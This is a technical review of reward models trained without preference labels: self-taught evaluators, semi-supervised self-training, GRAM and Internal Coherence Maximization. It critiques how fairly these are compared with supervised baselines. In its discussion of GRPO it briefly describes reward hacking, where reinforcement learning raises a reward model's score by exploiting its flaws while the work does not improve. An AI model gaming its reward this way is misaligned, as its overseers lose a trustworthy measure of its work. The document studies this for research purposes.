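# Unsupervised reward models for language models and how fairly they are compared with supervised ones

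## What reward models do and what training without labels means

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model so that good answers become more likely. They usually build a reward model by supervised learning. People or language models compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. This record is called a preference label. Training then adjusts the reward model until it gives the better answer the higher score.

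Some researchers now train reward models without preference labels. In their place, they have tried using comparisons a model makes between its own answers, sets of labels chosen because they agree with one another, the true continuation of a web page paired with a false one, and the probability a language model assigns to each step of a solution being correct.

The usual reasons for doing without labels are their cost and their noise. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy ceiling of 60 to 70% for some older preference test sets, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Cost is a weaker reason where a language model can do the judging. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated that a single GPT-4o judge could label ten existing preference datasets, about 849,000 pairs, for roughly $1,980. The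 case for doing without labels is stronger where judging is hard. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in written solutions, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. Its last layer turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a scoring head, a small layer whose single output is the score, read after the model has processed the whole answer. The head starts with random weights, so its first scores are close to noise, even though the backbone already represents a great deal about the text. A backbone with a random head is a useful untrained control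 because any gain over it comes from the reward training.

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

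Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would change the weights much more. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss. A score of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and nothing in the loss makes it comparable with a score on another prompt.

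This use of the model stretches its original purpose. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts it with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, and the answers the reward model must later score appear in none, so it has to predict their scores from features of the text. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on what the backbone already represents, which also matters when comparing reward models with different backbones.

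### Selecting answers and training on scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model, called the policy, produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The policy's weights do not change. Selection can only help if at least one of the N answers is good. For problems with a definite final answer, an alternative is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer and needs no reward model.

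In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The policy produces a group of answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. It keeps the changes small by limiting the size of each update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the policy.

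Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. This is exactly right for best-of-N, but GRPO also depends on the relative spacing of the scores. Adding a constant to every score or doubling them all changes nothing. Changing scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 to 9, 1, 1 and 0 keeps the ranking, but the two middle answers get −0.48 after normalization instead of 0. Reinforcement learning also searches, in effect, for whatever raises the score, including flaws in the reward model, so the score can rise without the work getting better, which is called reward hacking.

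### Whole answers and single steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a long derivation with one mistake gets a low score at that step. Whether a step is correct can be unclear after an earlier mistake. For example, if step three wrongly concludes that x = 2, step four may apply valid algebra to that wrong value. Researchers therefore often label only the first wrong step.

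A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators hired by Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for problems from the competition-level MATH set, and 51.8% for problems from the Olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. A reward computed by checking the final answer against a known one, often called a verifiable reward, would give all of these solutions full reward.

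Some process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, rather than measure correctness. Developers can produce training labels for such a model automatically by having a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This method needs no annotators, but it still needs the answer key.

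### The tests and their chance levels

Reported scores mean little without the score that guessing would earn, and the tests differ widely on this point.

| Test | What it contains | What counts as success | Level reached by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 1 | Prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer | The chosen answer scores higher | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly prompts with one good answer and three bad ones | The good answer outscores all three | 25%, except in one domain |
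| ProcessBench | 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems | Finding the first wrong step, or that there is none | Roughly 10 to 16 points, estimated from step counts |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | The policy's final answer is correct | The policy's own accuracy without the reward model |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems from MATH | The policy's final answer is correct | The policy's own accuracy without the reward model |

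Lambert and colleagues built the first RewardBench from pairs of answers in chat, safety and reasoning, and included older preference test sets at half weight. The reasoning part contains 447 mathematics pairs and 984 programming pairs. Each mathematics pair has a reference answer written by a person and a wrong answer written by a model, so a reward model may gain some of its points by recognising style.

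RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than its predecessor, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its prompts come from unreleased user queries, which lowers the risk of contamination (test problems appearing in a model's training data). The final score is the plain average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. The chance level is 25% in the first five. In the ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers, and the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one and on how wide the gap is. A random scorer would seldom rank every right answer above every wrong one. In practice, the floor for the whole test is still near 25%. Five untrained heads that Fan and colleagues tested on a Llama backbone with 3 billion parameters averaged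 about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%.

The mathematics domain, which matters most for reasoning, has only 183 prompts. At an accuracy of 60%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about seven points either way. If there is no other evidence, two reward models that score five points apart in this domain may well be equally good.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues use a different measure, an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that do not. A model that always answers "no error" gets 100% on the solutions without errors, zero on the rest, and an F1 of zero. The chance level in the table assumes a uniform guess among the steps and the verdict "no error". This gives about 16 points on the GSM8K part, where solutions have about five steps, and about 10 on the part from OlympiadBench,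 another Olympiad-level set, where they have about nine. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to find the errors, averaged 5.1, which is below chance, probably because it strongly favoured one verdict.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the policy writes the answers and the reward model picks among them, so the baseline depends on the policy. If a policy solves 80% of problems on a single attempt, picking at random among its answers also gives 80% on average, and a best-of-N result of 84% is a gain of four points. Majority voting is a second baseline and usually scores higher than random picking.

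A reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness rather well for selection, but much less reliably for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and average accuracy on the tasks. They also trained one policy with 17 different reward models, using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. The policy's average task score was 54.1 at the start. A reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2, while the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. Malik and colleagues think the main cause is that the higher-scoring reward model was built on a backbone trained differently from the policy's.

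### Where supervision can enter

"Without labels" can describe very different amounts of human help, because supervision has at least six ways into a reward model.

- Preference labels from people are the obvious one.
- A stronger model's judgments can replace them. One of the training sets that Malik and colleagues used has 270,000 pairs, all judged by GPT-4o. No person compared the answers, but whatever taught GPT-4o to judge is now in the labels.
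- Known final answers can serve as labels directly, or as the raw material for step labels.
- A written task description, such as a prompt that explains to a judging model what makes an answer good, carries its writer's standards with it.
- The backbone may already have been through training on human feedback. With the same mix of preference data, reward models on the plain Llama 8B backbone reached 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and those on its instruction-tuned version 72.8. For Qwen 7B the figures were 68.2 and 73.3.
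- Labelled data may decide the settings. A researcher who tries five learning rates and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has used the benchmark's gold labels, the ones it treats as correct, even if no label ever entered the loss. The same goes for thresholds: for two process reward models that give numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off between right and wrong steps that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of their own test.

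Calling a reward model "unsupervised" is ambiguous unless the writer says which kind of supervision was missing. Fan and colleagues trained four reward models on web text without preference labels. Two started from plain pretrained Llama models, and two from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, a process that commonly draws on human demonstrations and preferences. All four are unsupervised in the sense that their reward training used no preference labels, but the Qwen pair does not qualify if the word means that no human judgment of answers shaped the model at any stage. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also start from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but they describe their setup more precisely as unsupervised with respect to step-level correctness labels, which that model's earlier training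 had not included.

A standard strict enough to count writing the pretraining text and choosing the task as supervision would leave nothing unsupervised, so it is not very useful. Yang and colleagues accept that human intent always enters through objectives, initial data and tools, and look at which parts of the learning process still need people to keep supplying something. For reward models, this means naming the missing label and listing the supervision that remains.

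### What a comparison can hold equal

A claim that an unsupervised reward model "matches" a supervised one depends just as much on the choice of opponent. A matched baseline is a supervised reward model that shares stated properties with the unsupervised one. It can share any of these:

- Parameter count: the two models have about the same number of weights.
- Backbone: both start from the same pretrained model, at the same stage of its later tuning.
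- Training examples: both learn from the same prompts and answers, and only the source of the training signal differs.
- Number of labels: the supervised model gets as many labelled comparisons as the unsupervised one constructs for itself.
- Training procedure: the loss, the optimiser, the number of passes through the data and the effort spent on tuning are the same.
- Compute: both use the same amount of processor time, including the time spent on generating answers or labels.

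Parameter count is the easiest property to match when comparing reward models, but it is a poor proxy for the others. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned Llama 8B and Qwen 7B backbones on the same combined preference data. The best model from each backbone had almost the same RewardBench 2 average, 72.8 and 73.3. But on mathematics, which most of the unsupervised methods target, the Llama model scored 61.7 and the Qwen model 71.6.

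More closely matched comparisons are possible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added preference labels to a dataset that already had numerical ratings, so that reward models trained on comparisons and on ratings could be compared using the same data. Gadetsky and colleagues went further and trained a supervised version of their unsupervised model with the same data and architecture. However, the unsupervised model learned by reinforcement learning, while the supervised one learned by ordinary supervised training on the labels. The unsupervised model also used more compute, taking about 5.5 hours to train on eight H200 processors, compared with about 4.25 hours for the supervised one.

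## Evaluators trained on comparisons that a model makes for itself

If a model writes two answers, one of them deliberately bad, nobody has to label the pair. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator entirely on such pairs. A successor, also from Meta, outperformed it within six months. It is still the best case to start with because the paper also reports results for the same starting model trained in the same way on labelled data.

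The evaluator is a judge, a language model that receives an instruction and two answers, writes out its reasons and ends with a verdict for A or B. It can be used for many of the same tasks as a reward model with a scoring head, but it needs a pair of answers to compare, and writing the reasons makes it slower.

### How the labels come about

The method turns an instruction into a training example as follows:

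1. The researchers take instructions that people typed to a chatbot, from a public collection called WildChat. A language model sorts them by topic, and the researchers keep 20,582 about reasoning.
2. A model answers each instruction in the normal way.
3. The same model writes an altered instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and answers that as well as it can. A question about the causes of a war might become one about its consequences. The new answer may be excellent, but it should be a poor answer to the original question, so it serves as a decoy.
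4. The judge receives the original instruction with both answers in random order, and produces 15 written judgments.
5. The researchers discard every judgment that prefers the decoy and keep one of the others at random. If all 15 prefer the decoy, the example drops out.
6. They fine-tune the starting model on the judgments they kept. The improved judge then writes the judgments for the next round.

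Each round starts again from the original weights, so the judge improves only through better training data. As it improves, it judges harder pairs correctly, and those pairs can then enter the training set.

The constructed label can be wrong. In a training example printed in the paper, the task is to find the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same formula and give 35%. The judgment nevertheless prefers one because it uses the phrase "percentage difference" where the other uses "percentage calculation". The decoy was also a good answer, so the judge was trained on a written justification for a difference that hardly existed.

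The comparisons also came partly from another model. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct wrote the answer pairs and the first round of judgments. When Llama wrote both, the judge scored 81.4 on RewardBench after the first round, instead of 83.9.

### Five rounds against labelled data

In the paper's main comparison, a model scored 88.3 after five rounds of training without preference labels. The same starting model scored 85.6 after a single round of training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 examples rated by people. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also ran further rounds on the labelled data, and the gap is smaller when both methods are compared after the same number of rounds.

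| Round | Overall, constructed pairs | Overall, HelpSteer2 | Chat Hard, constructed pairs | Chat Hard, HelpSteer2 | Reasoning, constructed pairs | Reasoning, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 74.2 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
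| 5 | 88.3 | not reported | 84.2 | not reported | 81.0 | not reported |

The labelled judge leads after one round and trails by 0.7 points after four. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so sampling error alone is about a point either way, and the gap is too small to show which judge is better. The order of the answers matters more, since the final judge scores 85.5 when the better answer always comes first and 91.1 when it always comes last.

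The labelled judge scores 2.9 to 4.1 points higher on reasoning in every round. A likely cause is that a decoy is usually a sound answer to the wrong question. Training on decoys can teach a judge to notice irrelevance, but few decoys contain a plausible derivation with a mistake in it.

The constructed pairs lead overall because of Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with deliberately tricky pairs. Averaged over the other three parts, one round of training with labels scores higher (90.8) than five rounds without them (89.7). Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which many of the wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction, much like the decoys. This similarity probably helps the Chat Hard score but can't fully explain it, since one round of training on pairs constructed the same way from coding instructions gave a Chat Hard score of 55.9, below the starting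 model's.

How well matched were the two judges in other respects?

- **Backbone.** Both started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned with human feedback. This is fair to both, but it limits the conclusion. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues say themselves that the method needs a starting model already "reasonably aligned" to human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether constructed pairs can replace *additional* labels, and cannot show that a judge could do without human feedback altogether.
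- **Amount of data.** The constructed set began with about twice as many examples as HelpSteer2. Extra examples are cheap when a model writes them, so this is a real advantage of the method, but it means the comparison does not isolate the quality of the labels.
- **Written reasoning.** This was equal. For HelpSteer2, the researchers worked out the better answer from the human ratings, then sampled judgments and kept those that agreed with it.
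- **Choice of checkpoint.** The researchers chose among saved versions of the model by accuracy and position bias on a held-out set. They compared several design choices on RewardBench itself, however, including the topic of the instructions and the model that wrote the pairs. The main run uses the options that scored best there, so the benchmark's gold labels may have shaped the recipe.

Both judges write their reasons, which makes the comparison clean, but training a judge to do this may not be the best use of HelpSteer2. An ordinary scoring reward model from Nvidia, built on a Llama 3 model of the same size and trained on the same dataset, scored 88.8 overall and 90.7 on reasoning. The unlabelled judge roughly matches it overall but scores almost ten points lower on reasoning. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by people, the unlabelled judge's agreement with those people rose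 only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

### Keeping some of the labels

Other researchers kept real answer pairs but tried to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first train a model on a small labelled set. The model then predicts the better answer in each unlabelled pair. The researchers add only the predictions made with at least 80% confidence to the labelled set, then train again and repeat. The filter is essential because, as they point out, training on all of the model's predictions would just reproduce the same model.

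The experiments started with about 700,000 labelled pairs and hid most of the labels. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, given one sixteenth of the labels, scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 84.2, compared with 86.2 for the same model trained on all the labels. For the smaller Gemma-2B, which got a quarter of the labels, the same process raised the score from 52.4 to 62.5, compared with 65.8 with all the labels.

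This comparison is better matched than the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators* because the backbone, prompts and answers are all the same. Its result is more modest, since self-training recovers most but not all of what the hidden labels would have added. One sixteenth of this dataset is still almost 44,000 labelled pairs, over four times as many as HelpSteer2 provides. He and colleagues also applied the method to PairRM without any initial labelled data, and its score rose from 58.0 to 70.1, but PairRM was already a trained reward model.

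Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, put the unlabelled data first. Their model sees a prompt x and learns to write two answers to it, y_a and y_b, with no indication of which is better:

loss = −log P(y_a, y_b | x)

This stage teaches the model to predict what different answers to a prompt look like, but not which to prefer. The idea is that the model will later need fewer labels to learn how to compare them. In the next stage, the model sees both answers and learns from labelled comparisons to output A or B. Training uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain.

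With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, GRAM scored 85.1 on RewardBench. A model trained on the same labelled data to output A or B scored 80.0, or 80.7 with label smoothing, so the unlabelled stage added roughly four points. An ordinary scoring reward model trained on that data scored 74.1. GRAM still used all the general preference labels, so these figures show only that unlabelled data can add to labels. The evidence that it can replace them comes from adapting GRAM to a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, GRAM was 75.6% accurate at judging summaries, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons reached 77.8%.

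*Self-Taught Evaluators* trains its judge without preference labels, but the judge starts from a model already trained with human feedback. Semi-supervised reward modelling removes most of the labels but still starts with a substantial labelled set. GRAM uses a full set of general labels and reduces the number needed for each new task.

### What replaced these results

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on this work. It reuses the WildChat pairs, with their decoys, and adds 4,141 pairs of solutions to MATH problems, in which one solution reaches the known final answer and the other does not. Its judge, EvalPlanner, writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out. Training makes reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely and reasoning that led to the wrong one less likely.

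EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, and much of its improvement may come from using known answers to math problems. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 MATH problems and no decoys, the same starting model's score rose from 84.0 to 90.5. The known answers are correctness labels, so EvalPlanner no longer counts as unsupervised.

The 2024 method looks less impressive on harder tests. Saha and colleagues ran a released version of the Self-Taught Evaluator on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from content, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It scored 73.6 on RM-Bench, against 64.9 for plain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On JudgeBench it scored 48.3, against 50.3 for the plain model, so there is no sign that the training helped there.

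The Llama-3.1-70B version of EvalPlanner can be compared on the same tests with Skywork-Critic, a judge built on the same model and trained on 80,000 labelled pairs. EvalPlanner was level with it on RewardBench (93.9 against 93.3), ahead on RM-Bench (80.0 against 74.1) and behind on JudgeBench (50.9 against 57.1), so the result depends on which benchmark is chosen.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on the same kind of data, about 17,000 decoy pairs and 5,000 MATH pairs, using reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge gets a reward of 1 when its verdict agrees with the constructed label or the answer key, and 0 otherwise. This training raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score from 48.6 to 60.0 on JudgeBench and from 85.4 to 93.3 on RewardBench. The RewardBench figure calls for some caution, because Whitehouse and colleagues chose their model by its score on that benchmark.

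Another of the tests, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures correctness and human preference separately. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer is verifiably correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that people had compared by preference.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on a million labelled pairs, with reasons for each label written by a helper model that had learned to do so from 40,500 human-annotated examples. The judge then went through three rounds of self-training on unlabelled pairs. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, against 79.2 for a judge trained on the same labelled pairs. That gain reflects the combined effect of the unlabelled data and the written reasons, and the method uses far more human supervision than the Self-Taught Evaluator did.

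In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the constructed-label method to images. For descriptions, a model inserts errors into an answer, such as a wrong colour or number, to make a worse one. For questions with short answers, the answer the model gives most often counts as the better one. Their 11-billion-parameter judge improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, a test of answer pairs where guessing would give about 50%. They used the test benchmarks to decide when to stop training.

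RewardBench 2 would be a better test for comparing these methods with current reward models, the best of which score high on it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on preference data that people and language models curated together, reports 86.5 for its best model with 8 billion parameters and 61.3 for one with 0.6 billion. The main results for J1 and GRAM-R² are on other tests, so they cannot be compared directly with these scores. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

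A RewardBench 2 average for a judge trained on decoys would also need to be broken down by domain. Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers in the Focus domain by having a language model rewrite the prompt slightly and then answer the rewritten version. The decoys are made in almost exactly the same way, so a high score in that domain would be weak evidence of the judge's ability in mathematics or factuality.

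## Labels chosen because they agree with one another

A decoy comes with its label, because a model wrote it to be the worse answer, but most collections of answers are unlabeled. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a way to label them. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), chooses the labels for all the examples together so that a language model can predict each label from the rest.

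The main experiments with ICM use models that have only been pretrained, unlike the judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Wen and colleagues assume that such a model already represents concepts like mathematical correctness and helpfulness, so training only has to bring them out, which they call elicitation.

Burns, Ye and colleagues made an earlier attempt at the same thing with contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to another, then trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations for both. The classifier has to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one and are far from 0.5. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge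 discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a classifier can meet these conditions perfectly using any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, CCS often learned to detect the word and ignored the review.

### The score

ICM gives every possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The first term measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others:

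P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples)

Here x_i is an example and y_i its label. To compute one term of the sum, the researchers put all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and record the probability the model gives to the label they left out. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, so values closer to zero are better.

I(D) counts contradictions. Two solutions to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, nor can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both be true. Without this term, the search could label every example "True", which is easy to predict but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels, without using labelled validation data.

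A later version of the paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label these true or false, and four of them contain no contradiction. The paper gives no probabilities for this example, so those below are invented to show the arithmetic, with α set to 50.

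| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

The last row has two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, once from each side. The third row scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness fits both honesty and hacking unit tests.

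The second row reverses every label in the first, so it is just as free of contradictions, and its labels also fit together as judgments of what is *harmful*. It scores lower only because the statements contain the word "harmless" and the model has learned from its pretraining text how people use that word. By contrast, the CCS loss does not determine which side of the classifier means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. In ICM, the wording of the task determines which labels mean "harmless", which makes the wording a form of supervision.

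### The search

A set of 2,560 true-or-false examples has 2^2560 possible labellings, far too many to try. Wen and colleagues therefore use an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on, so that it does not get stuck. It works like this:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions among them.
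2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to a labelled one are about 100 times more likely to come up.
3. Show the model the examples labelled so far, and give the new one whichever label the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples. Adopt the best combination if it raises the score. The older label may be the one that changes.
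5. Compare the score with what it was before step 2. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls to 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. At these temperatures, the search accepts a loss of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step, 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000.

Starting with eight labels is a compromise between labeling every example and labeling none. When Wen and colleagues labeled every example at the start, the search often got stuck close to those poor initial labels. With no labels, the model had nothing to show it what the task was, and it guessed almost at random. In a test with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, starting from labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately, because later steps could revise them.

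The researchers then use the finished labels like any others, either fine-tuning the model on them or putting them in a prompt as examples, and measure accuracy on a separate test set.

### Fine-tuning in place of prompting

This procedure has two practical problems. All the labelled examples must fit into one prompt, and a single conversation from a chatbot's training data can run to thousands of tokens. The search labels one example at a time, and calculating the score each time requires a prediction for every example labelled so far.

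The later version of the paper adds a scalable variant, which replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning:

1. The pretrained model labels the whole dataset without seeing any labelled examples.
2. Within each group of logically linked examples, the most confident label stays and the others change to agree with it.
3. The researchers split the dataset at random into several parts, called folds, and keep linked examples in the same fold.
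4. For each fold, they fine-tune a copy of the model on all the *other* folds and use it to relabel this one. They repair contradictions as in step 2.
5. They merge the new labels and repeat.

With ten folds, each label depends on about 90% of the other labels instead of all of them. The folds also keep the model from simply reproducing its own predictions, because no copy relabels an example it was trained on.

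The variant has the same aim as the original search but is a different algorithm. It never calculates U(D), and it has no temperature and no step for rejecting a label. The benchmark results below come from the original search, and the later results with Claude come from the variant, so success in one setting is only indirect evidence of success in the other.

### Results on the same backbone and examples

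Wen and colleagues turned three datasets into true-or-false tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless, so this task is the closest to ordinary reward modelling. Each training set has between 2,048 and 2,560 examples. The model is Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two.

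| Training signal | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | about 48 | about 60 | about 50 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| One human label per pair | – | – | 65.5 |

This is a better matched baseline than any in the work on decoys. The supervised and unsupervised models share a backbone, training examples and number of labels. They differ in the source of the labels and the compute used to find them.

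On GSM8K, ICM comes within 1.1 points of gold labels, a gap smaller than the sampling error on 2,971 test examples. The gold labels are fairly strict, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also checked the steps of each solution against a reference. But the task is narrow, since the model only gives a single verdict on a short solution, and 77% is well below what one would want from a verifier for grade-school mathematics.

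On Alpaca, ICM scored 2.5 points higher than supervision with noisy human labels. Each training pair had one person's label, while the test labels came from a majority vote among four. The lead could also be chance, because sampling error alone on 933 test pairs is about three points either way. It seems safe to say that ICM did no worse than single human labels.

A bigger problem with the TruthfulQA figure of 90.9 is that it is not a purely unsupervised result. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic's blog, describes ICM's consistency rule for this dataset as a ban on marking two different answers to one question correct. But *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that the rule is built from the gold labels. Two answers to a question must get the same label if their gold labels agree,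 and opposite labels if they differ. This does not reveal which answers are true, but if the model is sure about one of them, the rule determines the rest. The same paper reports that its authors could not reproduce ICM's labelling runs and that simpler methods do nearly as well.

Wen and colleagues had worried about leaks because their results looked "too good to be true". They removed the labels from a copy of the data and reran the method, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. Both checks could miss a grouping that someone had made from the labels beforehand.

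Contamination could also explain the scores, since Llama may have seen these public datasets during pretraining. The later version of the paper argues against this, partly by noting that the plain model scores close to chance when simply prompted. This is weak evidence, because ICM's own success shows that a model can hold information that simple prompting does not bring out, and memorised answers could be hidden in the same way. The experiments on Claude are better evidence, because the preference data used in them was not in the pretraining text.

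Another task tests the case that motivates the approach, where people are poor judges. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the man's. Five recruited annotators scored 60% on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% with gold labels. Labels from those annotators would have been nearly worthless, so a method that ignores them has an obvious advantage. The task also suits ICM because the pretraining text contains a lot of writing by men and women, often with names attached.

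### Equally accurate labels that do not agree

Language models can learn from fairly noisy labels, so Wen and colleagues tested whether the coherence of ICM's labels mattered or only their accuracy. They corrupted a set of correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels gave substantially better test results on every benchmark.

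Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this test on a different kind of task, predicting the opinions of particular groups. Feng also helped develop ICM. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM labels used as examples gave 71.7% accuracy on survey answers from different countries and 81.9% on those of American political groups. Gold labels gave 71.2% and 81.0%. Randomly altered labels whose accuracy was within half a point of that of ICM's labels did about eight points worse on both surveys. On the international survey, they did no better than giving the model no examples.

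Unlike random errors, ICM's errors tend to follow a pattern. If the model consistently misjudges a certain kind of solution as correct, ICM will label all such solutions correct, and the set remains easy to learn from. This helps average accuracy, but patterned errors can also teach a reward model to consistently prefer one kind of bad answer. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such preferences, and test accuracy would not distinguish these errors from random ones.

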